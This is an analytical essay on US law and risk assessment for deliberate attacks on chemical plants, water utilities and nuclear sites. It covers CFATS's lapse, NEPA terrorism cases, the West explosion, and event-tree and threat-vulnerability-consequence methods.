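Because utilities send EPA a certificate instead of the assessment itself, a thief can't obtain a national collection of water-system vulnerabilities by breaking into EPA's files. But EPA can't tell from a certificate whether the assessment was careful or whether the utility considered threats from its own staff, and residents know even less. Natural hazards go into the same assessment, so a utility's analysis of floods and earthquakes can end up as private as its analysis of sabotage.

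A waterworks with a large chlorine tank may be subject to both accident and security laws. Besides its accident filing under the Risk Management Program, it must prepare a water-security assessment that considers malevolent acts and the chemicals it stores. The two documents may describe the same chlorine release, but the waterworks does not share the security assessment.

The water duty is still in force, and utilities must review their assessments every five years. The smallest covered systems, serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people, had until 30 June 2026 to certify their latest review. They had up to six months more for the accompanying emergency plan, so the last deadline in EPA's schedule is 31 December 2026.

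### The chemical security law that lapsed

For chemical plants, Congress eventually filled the gap that GAO had described in 2003. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security established the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the program.

A company holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to answer an online questionnaire. The department used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk. It placed high-risk sites in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous, and their owners then had to study the sites' vulnerabilities and write a security plan. Higher tiers generally needed stronger protection, but the department could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, such as a certain type of fence.

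The program covered theft and tampering as well as the release of a toxic cloud. An attacker might steal a chemical to make a weapon elsewhere, or tamper with one so that it became dangerous later. A site with a modest worst-case circle could still matter for security, because a stolen chemical could cause harm far from the site.

Companies also had to check the backgrounds of insiders with access to sensitive areas, including any links to terrorism. The rules defined the attacker less precisely than the nuclear rule did, and their standards varied with the tier and the type of danger.

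The department labelled much of this information Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information and generally limited it to trained people who needed it for their work. Local officials could qualify, but a neighbour could not get a plant's assessment through a freedom-of-information request. The program did not cover several kinds of site regulated under other security laws, including drinking-water systems, nuclear facilities and many port facilities.

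The program's temporary authority from Congress expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. CISA could no longer enforce the rules. The lapse also ended the government's power to inspect security at the sites and the duty to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, according to Kinnard and Santana of the Associated Press.

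The law lapsed without a considered decision that chemical plants no longer needed it. Industry groups and law enforcement agencies supported reviving it, and 3E, a trade publication, described an attempt to do so through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress does not appear to have restored the program by late 2026. Companies may have kept their guards and fences, and they must still file accident scenarios, but the main federal duty to study attacks on chemical plants is gone.

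### Terrorism in environmental reviews

Unlike these laws, the National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to consider the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of a major project before approving it, usually in a document that the public can read. The Act does not require the agency to choose the safest option, but if the review must cover attacks, people living nearby may learn something about what an attack could do.

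The question reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, over a plan to store spent fuel in dry casks at Diablo Canyon in California. A local group asked the NRC to consider a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too far removed from the natural consequences of granting a licence, that nobody could calculate the risk, that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

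In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the court rejected all four. Its reasoning on causation centered on an earlier Supreme Court case, *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), about restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Residents had said that living with the risk of another accident would harm their mental health. The Supreme Court held that the Act requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the effect, and that this harm was too remote.

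The Ninth Circuit thought that case concerned a different link in the chain:

- Three Mile Island: licence → greater risk of an accident → psychological harm
- Diablo Canyon: licence → attack on the casks → radiation in the environment

The Diablo Canyon dispute was about whether the licence could lead to an attack, not about the last link in the causal chain, as at Three Mile Island. Nobody doubted that radiation would harm the environment. The court asked whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. The agency had trouble arguing that it was, because it was working hard at the time to protect nuclear sites from terrorists.

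The court rejected the other objections on more practical grounds. It said that an agency that can't put a number on a risk can still describe it. It also said that the group had asked for the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one, and that the NRC could withhold sensitive details and still do the analysis.

In *New Jersey v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit, whose area includes New Jersey and Pennsylvania, came to the opposite conclusion. The state wanted the NRC to consider an aircraft attack before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor. The court applied the requirement of a close causal relationship to the entire chain of events from the renewal to a release of radiation. It compared this requirement with proximate cause, the rule in civil liability that excludes harm too distant from a person's conduct. The court decided that the renewal was too remote a cause, because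 a third party would have to commit a crime, every government agency responsible for preventing it would have to fail, and the NRC had no control over the airspace.

The Ninth Circuit's account seems more persuasive for an attack on a new store of fuel. The NRC can limit the harm from such an attack by requiring, as licence conditions, measures such as stronger casks or a different layout. Those conditions still matter when a criminal chooses to attack. The Third Circuit's point about control is stronger for aircraft, although the NRC could still require a sturdier building or refuse the renewal.

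The Third Circuit's second reason was that the NRC had already concluded, in a general study of reactors, that sabotage would cause no more damage than the severe accidents it had analysed, and that New Jersey had not shown otherwise. This reasoning resembles EPA's view that the cause of a chemical release need not affect the worst-case distance. If the comparison between sabotage and accidents is correct, neighbours may be able to learn most of what they need to know about an attack from a published accident scenario, though this may not hold if attackers can defeat several safeguards together.

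The group's win in the Diablo Canyon case changed less than it had hoped. The NRC wrote an additional environmental review, withheld sensitive material, and concluded that an attack would not have a significant effect on the environment. The Ninth Circuit upheld the review in 2011. Outside that court's jurisdiction, the NRC kept its original position that environmental reviews need not consider attacks.

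### Environmental reviews since 2025

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to challenge an agency's choice of what to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway in Utah that would carry oil. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to examine the effects of separate oil wells and refineries, which it did not regulate. It also told judges to give agencies substantial deference over how far a review should go.

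Because of that deference, a court might now accept a short discussion of terrorism from the NRC, or perhaps none, if the agency gave a reasonable explanation. The Supreme Court's decision helps the NRC less on causation than it first appears to, because radiation from an attack on a reactor would come from the licensed project itself, not from a separate one, and the NRC regulates the project's security. The Court did not overrule the Ninth Circuit's decision by name, so the status of that ruling is uncertain until another case tests it.

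The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, used to set government-wide rules for environmental reviews, but these are also no longer in force. From 1978 to 1986, the rules required a worst-case analysis when an agency lacked important information. The Council then replaced that duty with a milder one to consider catastrophic effects, even improbable ones, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

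The Council withdrew all of its regulations in 2025, including that passage, so people who want agencies to study attacks lost a useful argument. The withdrawal matters less at the NRC, which, as an independent agency, had never accepted that the regulations bound it.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a definition of effects that leaves out those without "a reasonable nexus to radiological health and safety or the common defense and security". The attorneys general of Washington, California and other states, in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), object that the definition is narrower than the Act allows. They also oppose removing chances for the public to comment on draft reviews. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) notes that the new definition would leave out effects such as dust and noise.

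The proposed rule would not obviously exclude terrorism, since an attack on a reactor is clearly connected to both radiation and security. The NRC could still exclude attacks by arguing, as it did at Oyster Creek, that the licence would not cause them. A July 2026 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, which relied on *Seven County*, appeared to support several principles behind the proposal, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC planned to finish the rule by 18 December 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

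Since 29 April 2026, the NRC can approve many exemptions from its physical security and cybersecurity requirements without an environmental assessment, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. A plant could get permission to change its defences without any published review of how the change might affect the surrounding area.

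### Does covering attacks mean keeping the results secret?

In these examples, assessments that cover attacks are usually less open to the public. The nuclear, food, water and chemical laws all require or required work on deliberate harm, and none gives the public a site's full results. The Risk Management Program makes much more information public but does not require operators to consider attackers. The Diablo Canyon review is a partial exception, because the NRC had to discuss terrorism in a public document, although it withheld the sensitive parts.

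The rules also differ in how much they keep secret. The NRC publishes a general description of the attackers, the FDA publishes its method, and water utilities don't have to send the finished assessment even to their regulator. A law could cover attacks and still make the possible consequences public while withholding the weaknesses that would help someone cause them.

| | Duty | Attacker assumed | Insiders | Who sees the result | Position in late 2026 |
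|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Defend against the design basis threat | Trained, armed groups; vehicle bombs; cyber attack | Yes, as helpers and as a separate threat | The operator, the NRC and others with a need to know | In force; NRC has proposed looser rules |
| Food factories | Assess each production step and protect the weak ones | Anyone able to cause wide-scale harm by contamination | Yes, explicitly | The company, and FDA on inspection | In force |
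| Water utilities | Assess malevolent acts and natural hazards | Not specified in the statute; EPA supplies information | Not named, but the wording can include them | The utility; EPA receives only a certificate | In force |
| High-risk chemical sites | Study vulnerabilities and carry out a security plan | Terrorists who might release, steal or tamper with chemicals | Yes, through background checks | The company, the department and others with a need to know | Lapsed in July 2023; no revival apparent |
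| Environmental review of nuclear licences | Consider reasonably foreseeable effects; courts disagree about attacks | Terrorists, where the review includes them | No specific rule | The public, except for sensitive details | Courts still split; NRC has proposed narrower reviews |
| Risk Management Program, for comparison | Estimate the reach of a worst-case release | None required | None required | Regulators and planners; the public sees part | In force; EPA has proposed cuts |

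## The arguments for and against leaving deliberate acts out

People who argue about the exemption often mean different things by including deliberate acts. It can involve:

- planning: the operator studies what an intruder or insider could do, and prepares for it
- reporting: the operator also gives the results to a regulator or to emergency planners
- publication: the neighbours, and therefore everybody else, can read the results

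A person can consistently want planning and oppose publication. Food factories already study sabotage without telling their neighbours what they found.

Before EPA tightened the Risk Management Program in 2017, it proposed making companies post hazard information online and write a yearly summary for local officials. It dropped both requirements after some commenters raised security concerns, according to the State Attorneys General's *Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2018). Instead, companies had to give local planners any information the planners considered relevant, and the two sides could discuss how to keep it secure. A fire service could therefore learn details about a plant that were not posted online.

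### Whether publication would guide attackers

A worst-case filing identifies a dangerous chemical, the amount in one vessel and the number of people a release could reach. An attacker could use such filings to rank plants as targets. Unlike an accident scenario, a published attack scenario might make the event it describes more likely. The danger is greater if the document also explains which valve to open and when the guards change shifts.

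This is a good reason to be careful about publication. Sandman thinks companies should generally open their emergency planning files to the public, but in *Worst Case Scenarios* even he allows exceptions for security, especially when the worst case is a terrorist attack. How much attackers learn from filings is an empirical question.

But the argument is not a reason to avoid planning for deliberate acts, and it is only a weak reason to withhold reports from officials who can keep them secret. It also doesn't justify the exemption in its present form, because the accident scenario already contains the facts most useful for ranking targets, and telling the operator to ignore saboteurs doesn't remove them.

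### What operators can and cannot control

An operator can inspect a pipe but can't know everyone who might want to damage it, because companies have no intelligence service and few police powers. If the law required companies to foresee crimes, they would have to guess, and those that guessed wrong could be blamed for what a criminal chose to do.

The main things an operator can't know are who will attack and when. It does know how much chlorine it keeps, where the tanks are, who has the keys and how quickly it could warn the neighbours, all of which affect how much harm an attack would do. Operators can't control earthquakes either, but EPA lets them count on a dike only if it would survive the event that broke the tank.

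Sandman goes further and says a company is as responsible for preventing sabotage as for preventing accidents. He compares it to a government laboratory, which he considers equally culpable whether someone steals a microbe or spreads it by accident. Equal responsibility seems too strong, because a determined thief can defeat reasonable locks. Operators should still have to take sensible precautions, but because they lack control over saboteurs, they shouldn't have to predict attacks correctly.

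### Defence as the state's work

Governments have armies, police and intelligence agencies, and terrorists who attack a chemical plant may be trying to hurt the whole country rather than the company. Making a fertiliser dealer pay for national defence would be unfair and ineffective. This is a strong argument for public funding and for limiting the size of attack a private company must resist.

However, the police don't decide whether a waterworks keeps one tonne of chlorine or forty. The Congressional Budget Office, in a paper on the private sector's response to terrorism, pointed out that businesses may have their own interest in reducing their vulnerability. That interest may be too weak, since a release could harm the neighbours far more than the owner. If so, leaving prevention to the state and the market would produce too little of it.

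The argument is even weaker as a reason for not telling the public. Sandman once worked with a factory whose real worst case was an explosion in the rail yard next door, where tank cars of explosive chemicals waited until the factory needed them. The managers didn't want to discuss it because transport accidents were the railway's responsibility. They may have been right about the law, but people living nearby needed to know about the risk, whoever was responsible for preventing an explosion. People also need to know about the risk of an attack, even if the police are supposed to stop it.

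### Whether safety agencies have the expertise

Safety engineers can often estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of similar valves. But an attacker can choose which valve to break, disable its backup at the same time and bring explosives. A safety inspector who applied the usual methods might approve a plan that would fail against a competent saboteur, and the approval would create false confidence.

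This is probably the best practical argument against simply adding the word "terrorism" to an accident form. But it concerns who should review the work, and an agency can hire specialists or share the job. In August 2013 President Obama put the heads of EPA, the Department of Labor and the Department of Homeland Security jointly in charge of a working group on chemical safety and security. A company can also hire a security consultant for its own planning, even though EPA lacks the expertise.

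### Where a worst case should stop

Someone can always imagine a larger attack than the one an operator describes, such as two truck bombs instead of one, or an airliner. Without a limit on which attacks to consider, an operator can't tell when it has complied, and the public may receive a document full of far-fetched scenarios.

Sandman agrees that nobody should take "worst case" literally. His example is an invasion from Mars coinciding with a plant accident, a scenario that neighbours would feel mocked to hear a company discuss. He advises companies to discuss any scenario that they have planned for, that someone inside has argued they should plan for, or that their critics are already talking about. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to be candid, but as a legal standard it would be easy to avoid, because a company could reduce what it had to disclose by discussing fewer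 scenarios internally.

A regulator can set the limit instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does so with the design basis threat, and EPA did so for accidents when it told operators to count one vessel. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, and attackers may exceed it. Because deliberate acts have no natural stopping point, a rule that covers them needs a boundary, but this doesn't mean the rule must exclude them all.

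### Whether security law already covers the matter

If another law makes a plant study attacks, repeating the work in an accident filing wastes money and creates a second document that could leak. This is a good argument wherever such a law covers the site. It partly justified the exemption for high-risk chemical plants until the federal anti-terrorism standards lapsed in 2023. The Risk Management Program did not add attacks after the lapse, so the exemption remains even though one of the best reasons for it no longer applies.

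Coverage was incomplete even while the standards were in force. Shea, Schierow and Szymendera (2013), in *Regulation of Fertilizers*, a Congressional Research Service report, described what happened at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas. The company had reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode under certain conditions, to EPA and the state. The security standards applied to a site with 2,000 pounds or more of transportable fertiliser containing at least 33% ammonium nitrate. If the whole stock was of this kind, then:

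- stock: 270 tons × 2,000 pounds = 540,000 pounds
- compared with the threshold: 540,000 ÷ 2,000 = 270 times

The company had nevertheless not contacted the Department of Homeland Security, which relied on companies to report themselves. The department added that West might not have counted as a high-risk site even if the company had reported it. The department's rules listed pure ammonium nitrate as a theft risk, and only a more combustible form as a danger on the site itself. A site could therefore hold hundreds of times the reporting threshold without anyone in government checking what a saboteur could do there.

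### The same harm and often the same safeguards

Chlorine has the same effect on a person's lungs whether a valve failed or somebody opened it. If people have a right to know that a release could reach their homes, that right doesn't depend on the cause. This is a strong reason for emergency plans to cover releases whatever their cause. It doesn't show that as much money should go to attacks as to leaks, because that also depends on how likely each is. The emergency response may also differ, since firefighters may have to wait while police look for an attacker who is still on the site.

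Many safeguards also limit the harm from both accidents and attacks. A plant that replaces a toxic chemical or keeps less of it has less that could leak or be attacked. In July 2012 Greenpeace, the United Steelworkers, the Sierra Club and others petitioned EPA to require inherently safer technology where feasible. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later recounted that they had cited the dangers of both accidents and terrorist attacks.

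Supporters of the exemption can also use this argument, because if good accident rules already protect against saboteurs, the rules needn't mention them. Smaller stocks do protect against both accidents and sabotage, but an accident study is unlikely to recommend better locks or closer control over who has the keys. Some safety measures may even help an attacker. In *When Outrage Is a Hazard* (The Synergist, 1995), Sandman pointed out that a company that teaches its workers never to turn a certain valve while engaging a certain switch may also be teaching them how to cause a disaster.

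### Whether the published worst case misleads

A family that reads a document called a worst-case scenario may reasonably conclude that nothing worse could happen, although an attack on several tanks could release more than the scenario describes. Sandman warns that a company can get into trouble for understating its worst case even if no disaster happens, because somebody only has to describe a worse event that is not too far-fetched.

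Much of the problem would go away if the filing were titled "the largest accidental release from a single vessel" and included a sentence explaining that a deliberate attack might release more. This would take almost no effort and give attackers very little information. The neighbours still wouldn't know how much further the larger cloud could travel, so this argument supports accurate labelling more clearly than it supports a full attack scenario.

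### How sabotage can become most of the remaining risk

Sandman argues that if a company is good at preventing accidents, the only disasters left that aren't exceedingly unlikely may be the intentional ones.

Some invented rates show how this could happen. Suppose that a plant has one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophic accident each year, and one chance in 10,000 of equally harmful sabotage. Sabotage's share of the total is:

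- 1/10,000 ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/10,000) = 1/11, or about 9%

The company then improves its equipment and training until the chance of an accident is only one in 100,000. If nothing else changes, the share becomes:

- 1/10,000 ÷ (1/100,000 + 1/10,000) = 10/11, or about 91%

The total risk at the plant has fallen to a tenth of what it was, while sabotage is as likely as before. But the best way to reduce the risk further may have changed. Eliminating every remaining accident would prevent one catastrophe in 100,000 years, while halving the rate of sabotage would prevent five. The better use of money depends on what each would cost.

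The calculation assumes that the accident controls do nothing at all against sabotage, which is often false. A smaller tank limits both kinds of release, while safety training might give a saboteur ideas. The result changes a great deal with the assumption:

| | Accidents per 100,000 years | Sabotage per 100,000 years | Total | Sabotage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvements | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
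| After, if the controls don't affect sabotage | 1 | 10 | 11 | 91% |
| After, if they also halve sabotage | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| After, if they work equally well against both | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| After, if they double sabotage | 1 | 20 | 21 | 95% |

The starting rate matters just as much. If sabotage began at one chance in a million instead of one in 10,000, and the controls didn't affect it, its share would rise only from about 0.1% to about 9%. Sandman's argument is therefore right about the direction of change at plants where the controls work mainly against accidents. It shows that a long record of fewer accidents is a poor reason to keep ignoring saboteurs, but it can't show that sabotage is likely at any particular plant, because that depends on the starting rate, which somebody has to estimate.

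### The explosion at West

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer site, and ammonium nitrate stored there exploded. The blast crushed buildings, threw debris into neighbouring communities and caused $230 million in damage. It killed 12 first responders and at least two other people. According to press reports cited by Shea and colleagues, investigators estimated that about 150 tons of ammonium nitrate were on the site that day and that 28 to 34 tons, about a fifth of the stock, exploded.

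The company had filed a risk management plan in 2011, but the official worst case did not have to cover ammonium nitrate, the substance that destroyed part of the town. Ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list for the program, an omission unrelated to the cause of the fire.

West became a leading example in the EPA's case for stronger rules, which the agency proposed in March 2016. The proposals included closer investigation of accidents, outside audits, studies of safer technology and better coordination with emergency services. In May, a few days before the comment period closed, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately.

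The Bureau does not appear to have withdrawn this finding, but it can still be disputed. In January 2016 the Chemical Safety Board had listed arson as one of three possible causes. When states later went to court over the EPA rules, they referred to "whatever dispute there may be about the cause" and did not concede the point. No trial appears to have tested the finding. Even if it is correct, whoever lit the fire may not have meant to blow up the site or known that this could happen.

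### How the arson finding delayed a safety rule

EPA published the final amendments in January 2017, just before the change of president. In February, industry groups asked the agency to reconsider them, and so did a group of states. In March the new EPA Administrator, Scott Pruitt, agreed and suspended the rule for 90 days. EPA then postponed it by another 20 months, to February 2019.

The main reason for reopening the rule was that the public had had so little time to comment on the Bureau's announcement. EPA also cited the announcement to support the longer delay. This reasoning has some merit. If a crime caused the disaster at West, the most prominent one in the agency's argument, then West is weaker evidence that companies need to investigate accidents better or hire outside auditors.

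Eleven states challenged the delay, in a separate case that the court combined with one brought by community and environmental groups. The New York Attorney General's *Opening Proof Brief for State Petitioners* (2017) answered the arson argument in four ways:

- EPA had known about the finding when it finished the rule. It had replied to four sets of comments on the subject and decided that no changes were necessary.
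- West was only one of several disasters behind the rule, some of which had happened years earlier.
- EPA had already considered security and cut back the disclosure requirements. The Bureau had not found that information released by the company helped anyone to start the fire.
- Whatever started the fire, the Chemical Safety Board had found that some of the deaths were avoidable, and resulted from a failure to tell the responders about the hazard.

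The last reply is the most persuasive. Firefighters need to know that a burning building contains explosive material, whether or not someone set the fire deliberately. They lacked that information, and an operator can report it to the emergency services without putting anything on the internet. The states' argument was weaker if they meant that the cause made no difference to any part of the rule, since a better accident investigation doesn't stop an arsonist.

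EPA had also undercut its own position. When it finalised the delay in June 2017, it said in a fact sheet that the amendments would help protect responders, workers and residents. It counted more than 1,517 reportable accidents in ten years, with 58 deaths. Even if West was among them, more than 1,500 would remain without it.

On 17 August 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck down the delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*, mainly because the Clean Air Act allows EPA to suspend a rule for only three months while it reconsiders it. The court also found the delay arbitrary. It held that the arson finding was "not a reasoned basis for delaying the entire Chemical Disaster Rule", and listed other disasters that EPA had relied on, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Opponents had claimed that the rule would create security risks, but EPA had admitted that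 it had not reached that conclusion.

The court did not decide whether the fire was arson or whether the Risk Management Program covers deliberate acts. It considered the relevance of arson only for the sake of argument. It also left EPA free to change the rule through the normal process, as long as the agency gave adequate reasons.

In December 2019, EPA repealed almost all of the 2017 accident-prevention requirements, along with the duty to share information with communities. The agency argued that the prevention measures lacked demonstrable benefits, and it relied on a Department of Justice report to justify repealing the information-sharing duty.

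Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration of Final Rule Entitled "Accidental Release Prevention Requirements"* (2020), filed on behalf of the community groups, objected that the public had not been able to comment on the Justice Department report. It also argued that EPA's own earlier reasoning required it to reopen the 2019 rule. EPA had reopened the 2017 rule because important news about West arrived just before comments closed, and the *Air Alliance Houston* decision had arrived just as late in the comment period for the 2019 rule.

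## Building the scenario and judging its likelihood

Anyone who includes deliberate acts in an assessment has to work out what an attacker could bring about and how seriously to take it. For accidents, engineers often use event trees. They start with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follow each branch of what could happen next until it ends in harm or safety. In *Combating Terrorism* (2003), the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson recommends event trees for terrorism too, though he admits they are much harder to apply there.

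One difficulty is that a saboteur can start from many places, and an analyst who lists only the ones that come to mind will miss some. It is safer to work backwards from the harm:

1. Decide which harm the site most needs to avoid.
2. List the safeguards that stand in its way.
3. Ask which of these safeguards one person or group could defeat together.
4. Set out the attacker that the assessment assumes.
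5. Look for design changes that would limit the harm whatever caused it.

Published security methods cover much of the same ground. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) describes a method whose first step uses the basic characteristics of a site to generate plausible scenarios. The next four steps assess, in order, the consequences, the site's vulnerability, the likelihood of an attack, and the costs and benefits of protection. Because likelihood is the fourth step, a team can do much useful work before it has to guess what terrorists are planning.

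### From the harm to the safeguards

Suppose a factory keeps a toxic gas in a closed building 400 metres from some houses. The team would start with the harm to avoid, which is residents breathing enough of the gas to be injured. Starting with "an intruder climbs the fence" would be worse, because the team would spend its time on fences and might forget the people who come in through the gate every morning.

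The harm should be severe but believable. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a seven-step method for infrastructure owners that aims at the "worst reasonable consequences". Iaiani observes in a doctoral thesis on industrial security that attacks can hurt people and the environment about as badly as major accidents do, so an accident filing with EPA can supply part of the estimate. But EPA's scenario counts only one vessel, so the team should add any others that the same attacker could reach.

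Next, the team lists the safeguards and what each one needs in order to work:

| Safeguard at the invented factory | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Gas detector | The control computer |
| Automatic shut-off valve | The control computer |
| Operator who closes a second valve by hand | An alarm from the detector |
| Closed building | Doors and vents that stay shut |
| Siren for the neighbours | A decision by the operator |

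Analysts can also check whether each safeguard would work in time. In *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism*, Baruch Fischhoff describes a project to write the perfect notice telling people to boil contaminated water. His team modelled the sequence of events for a waterborne parasite, from the water supply to the household, and assumed that everybody received the notice, believed it and boiled the water properly. Even then, the notice made no difference to a typical outbreak, because the tests detected the parasite only after people had drunk it. Money for improving notices would have been better spent on faster tests or on keeping the parasite out of the water.

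That contamination was accidental, but a team studying sabotage can make the same mistake. Fischhoff thinks such a model is worth building even if nobody puts numbers into it, because building it forces the experts to say how the parts are connected. He adds that leaving an issue out may do more damage than measuring it inaccurately.

### Safeguards that fail together

The factory appears to have five safeguards, but the detector and the automatic valve rely on the control computer, the operator relies on the detector, and the siren relies on the operator. Someone who took over the computer could defeat four of them, leaving only the building. This is a realistic concern. Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2021) studied cyber incidents at process plants between 1975 and 2020 and found that attackers could manipulate control and safety systems as well as office computers.

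Accident arithmetic can hide this weakness. Take another invented plant, with two safeguards that share no equipment. Each fails 1 time in 100, and something goes wrong that tests them both about once a year. The yearly chance that both fail by accident is:

- 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

As with the three tanks in the earlier example, this works only if the failures are independent, and a saboteur who disables both safeguards removes that independence. Suppose that each year there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody tries, and that half of such attempts succeed:

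- 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000, or 5 in 10,000

The total is now about 6 in 10,000, six times the accident figure. If the company adds a third safeguard that also fails 1 time in 100, an accident study would show the risk falling a hundredfold, to one in a million. But if the saboteur can disable all three safeguards as easily as two, the total risk to the neighbours falls only from about 6 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000.

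Good accident studies allow for floods and power cuts that disable several safeguards at once, but an attacker can search for the combination of failures that would do the most damage. Norman Rasmussen, whose 1975 study of reactor accidents established much of this kind of accident analysis, warned that it assumed failures were essentially random. For deliberate acts, he wrote, "such an assumption is surely not valid". The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a committee of outside scientists, quotes his warning.

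Wilson recalls that in 1975 he reviewed a study of a proposed fuel terminal. A gas company had paid $1.5 million for the study, which put the risk at 10⁻³⁵, a decimal point followed by 34 zeros and a one. The analysts had left out sabotage and terrorism. Even apart from these, the chance that they had overlooked something else must have been vastly greater than 10⁻³⁵.

### Setting the attacker

The scenario also needs to specify the attacker. Reactor operators can use the design basis threat, but a factory may have to write its own description. The description should cover at least the number of people involved, their access and technical knowledge, and how long they could work unnoticed. Considering two or three types of attacker, including an insider, is usually better than considering only one, because they would get past different safeguards.

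For the invented factory, one scenario could be: "A person with authorised access to the control room defeats every safeguard that relies on the computer. The building still keeps most of the gas from escaping, but no siren sounds unless somebody notices the leak by other means." This is enough detail to plan from, and it leaves out how anyone would carry out the sabotage.

The assumptions about the attacker come from experts, who may have little evidence. The National Research Council's 2010 committee found that the Department of Homeland Security had trouble getting regular access to terrorism specialists, so the choice of experts depended on who was available. The committee wanted the department to write down what the experts assumed about attackers' intentions and abilities, record disagreements, and check later who had been right. A plant manager who asks two security consultants for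 advice could do the same with very little effort.

A company can also ask a few people to play the attackers, an exercise known as red teaming. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 review, calls this a relatively inexpensive way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked, but notes that red teams reveal weaknesses without showing which defence is the best use of money. A red team may also fail to find a way in simply because it lacked imagination.

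### Changes that help whatever the cause

The last step is to ask what would limit the harm if an attacker got past every other safeguard. The invented factory could keep less gas, divide it between separate buildings, or fit an outlet so narrow that no command from the computer could empty the tank quickly. These changes also limit the harm from accidents, so the company can make them without knowing how likely sabotage is.

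Wilson bases his whole argument on this overlap. He thinks most industries neglect disastrous accidents that require a rare combination of circumstances. A terrorist will look for those combinations and make them more likely, so the best defence is to think through the rare accidents and guard against them. At Bhopal, in his view, the company stored more of the chemical than it needed, allowed people to live nearby, and failed to teach workers and neighbours simple precautions. Each failing made the disaster worse, whatever started it.

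He also praises a British study of a cluster of fuel and chemical tanks. He thinks readers can doubt its risk estimates, partly because it did not address international terrorism, but can hardly doubt that its simple improvements made the place safer. An assessment can therefore be useful even if readers doubt its risk estimates.

To test a design change, the team can run the same scenario three times, assuming first that all the emergency measures work, then that only some do, then that none do. If the houses are safe only when everything works, the factory depends on its emergency measures more than its managers may realise. The National Research Council's 2010 committee recommended models that can make this comparison for attacks, accidents and natural disasters.

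Measures that prevent accidents do not address every deliberate threat. For example, a smaller tank does not stop someone from stealing a little of the gas to use elsewhere. The 2010 committee also cites research by Golany and colleagues showing that the best way to divide a budget can differ between chance events and deliberate attackers. The next question is therefore how to compare sites when an attacker is choosing between them.

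### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

The best-known formula for this multiplies three quantities:

- risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attacks in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If a site has a 10% chance of attack in a year, half of attacks would succeed, and a success would kill 100 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 expected deaths a year. RAMCAP uses a formula of this kind. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) derives a similar one for both natural and human-caused hazards.

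The formula works reasonably well for floods, according to the 2010 committee. River records show how often the water reaches a given height, engineers can estimate whether a levee would hold, and property data show what the water would damage. The estimates may still be off by a factor of three to ten or more, but analysts know where the errors come from and can compare their predictions with real floods. Unlike an attacker, a river also can't choose a different target in response to defenses.

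Attackers may do exactly that. Take two invented sites, and assume that one attack will take place somewhere and that the attacker wants to cause as much harm as possible:

| | Vulnerability | Consequence | Expected loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Site B | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Site A with better defences | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |

The attacker would choose A at first, for an expected loss of 50. Better defences halve A's vulnerability and cut its expected loss to 25. The attacker can then switch to B and cause an expected loss of 40, so the defences reduce the overall expected loss by 10 (50 − 40), rather than by the 25 saved at A.

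Most of the money spent at A may have achieved nothing. Once A's vulnerability falls to 0.4, its expected loss is 40, the same as B's, and further improvements at A alone don't help. If reducing vulnerability by a given amount costs the same at either site, it would be better to split the work between them. Lowering A's vulnerability to about 0.33 and B's to about 0.42 takes the same total effort as halving A's, and brings the expected loss at each site to about 33. The gain is then about 17 instead of 10.

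The result depends on what the attacker does next:

| Attacker's response to the defences at A | Expected loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks A anyway | 25 | 25 |
| Switches to B | 40 | 10 |
| Is equally likely to do either | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Gives up | 0 | 50 |

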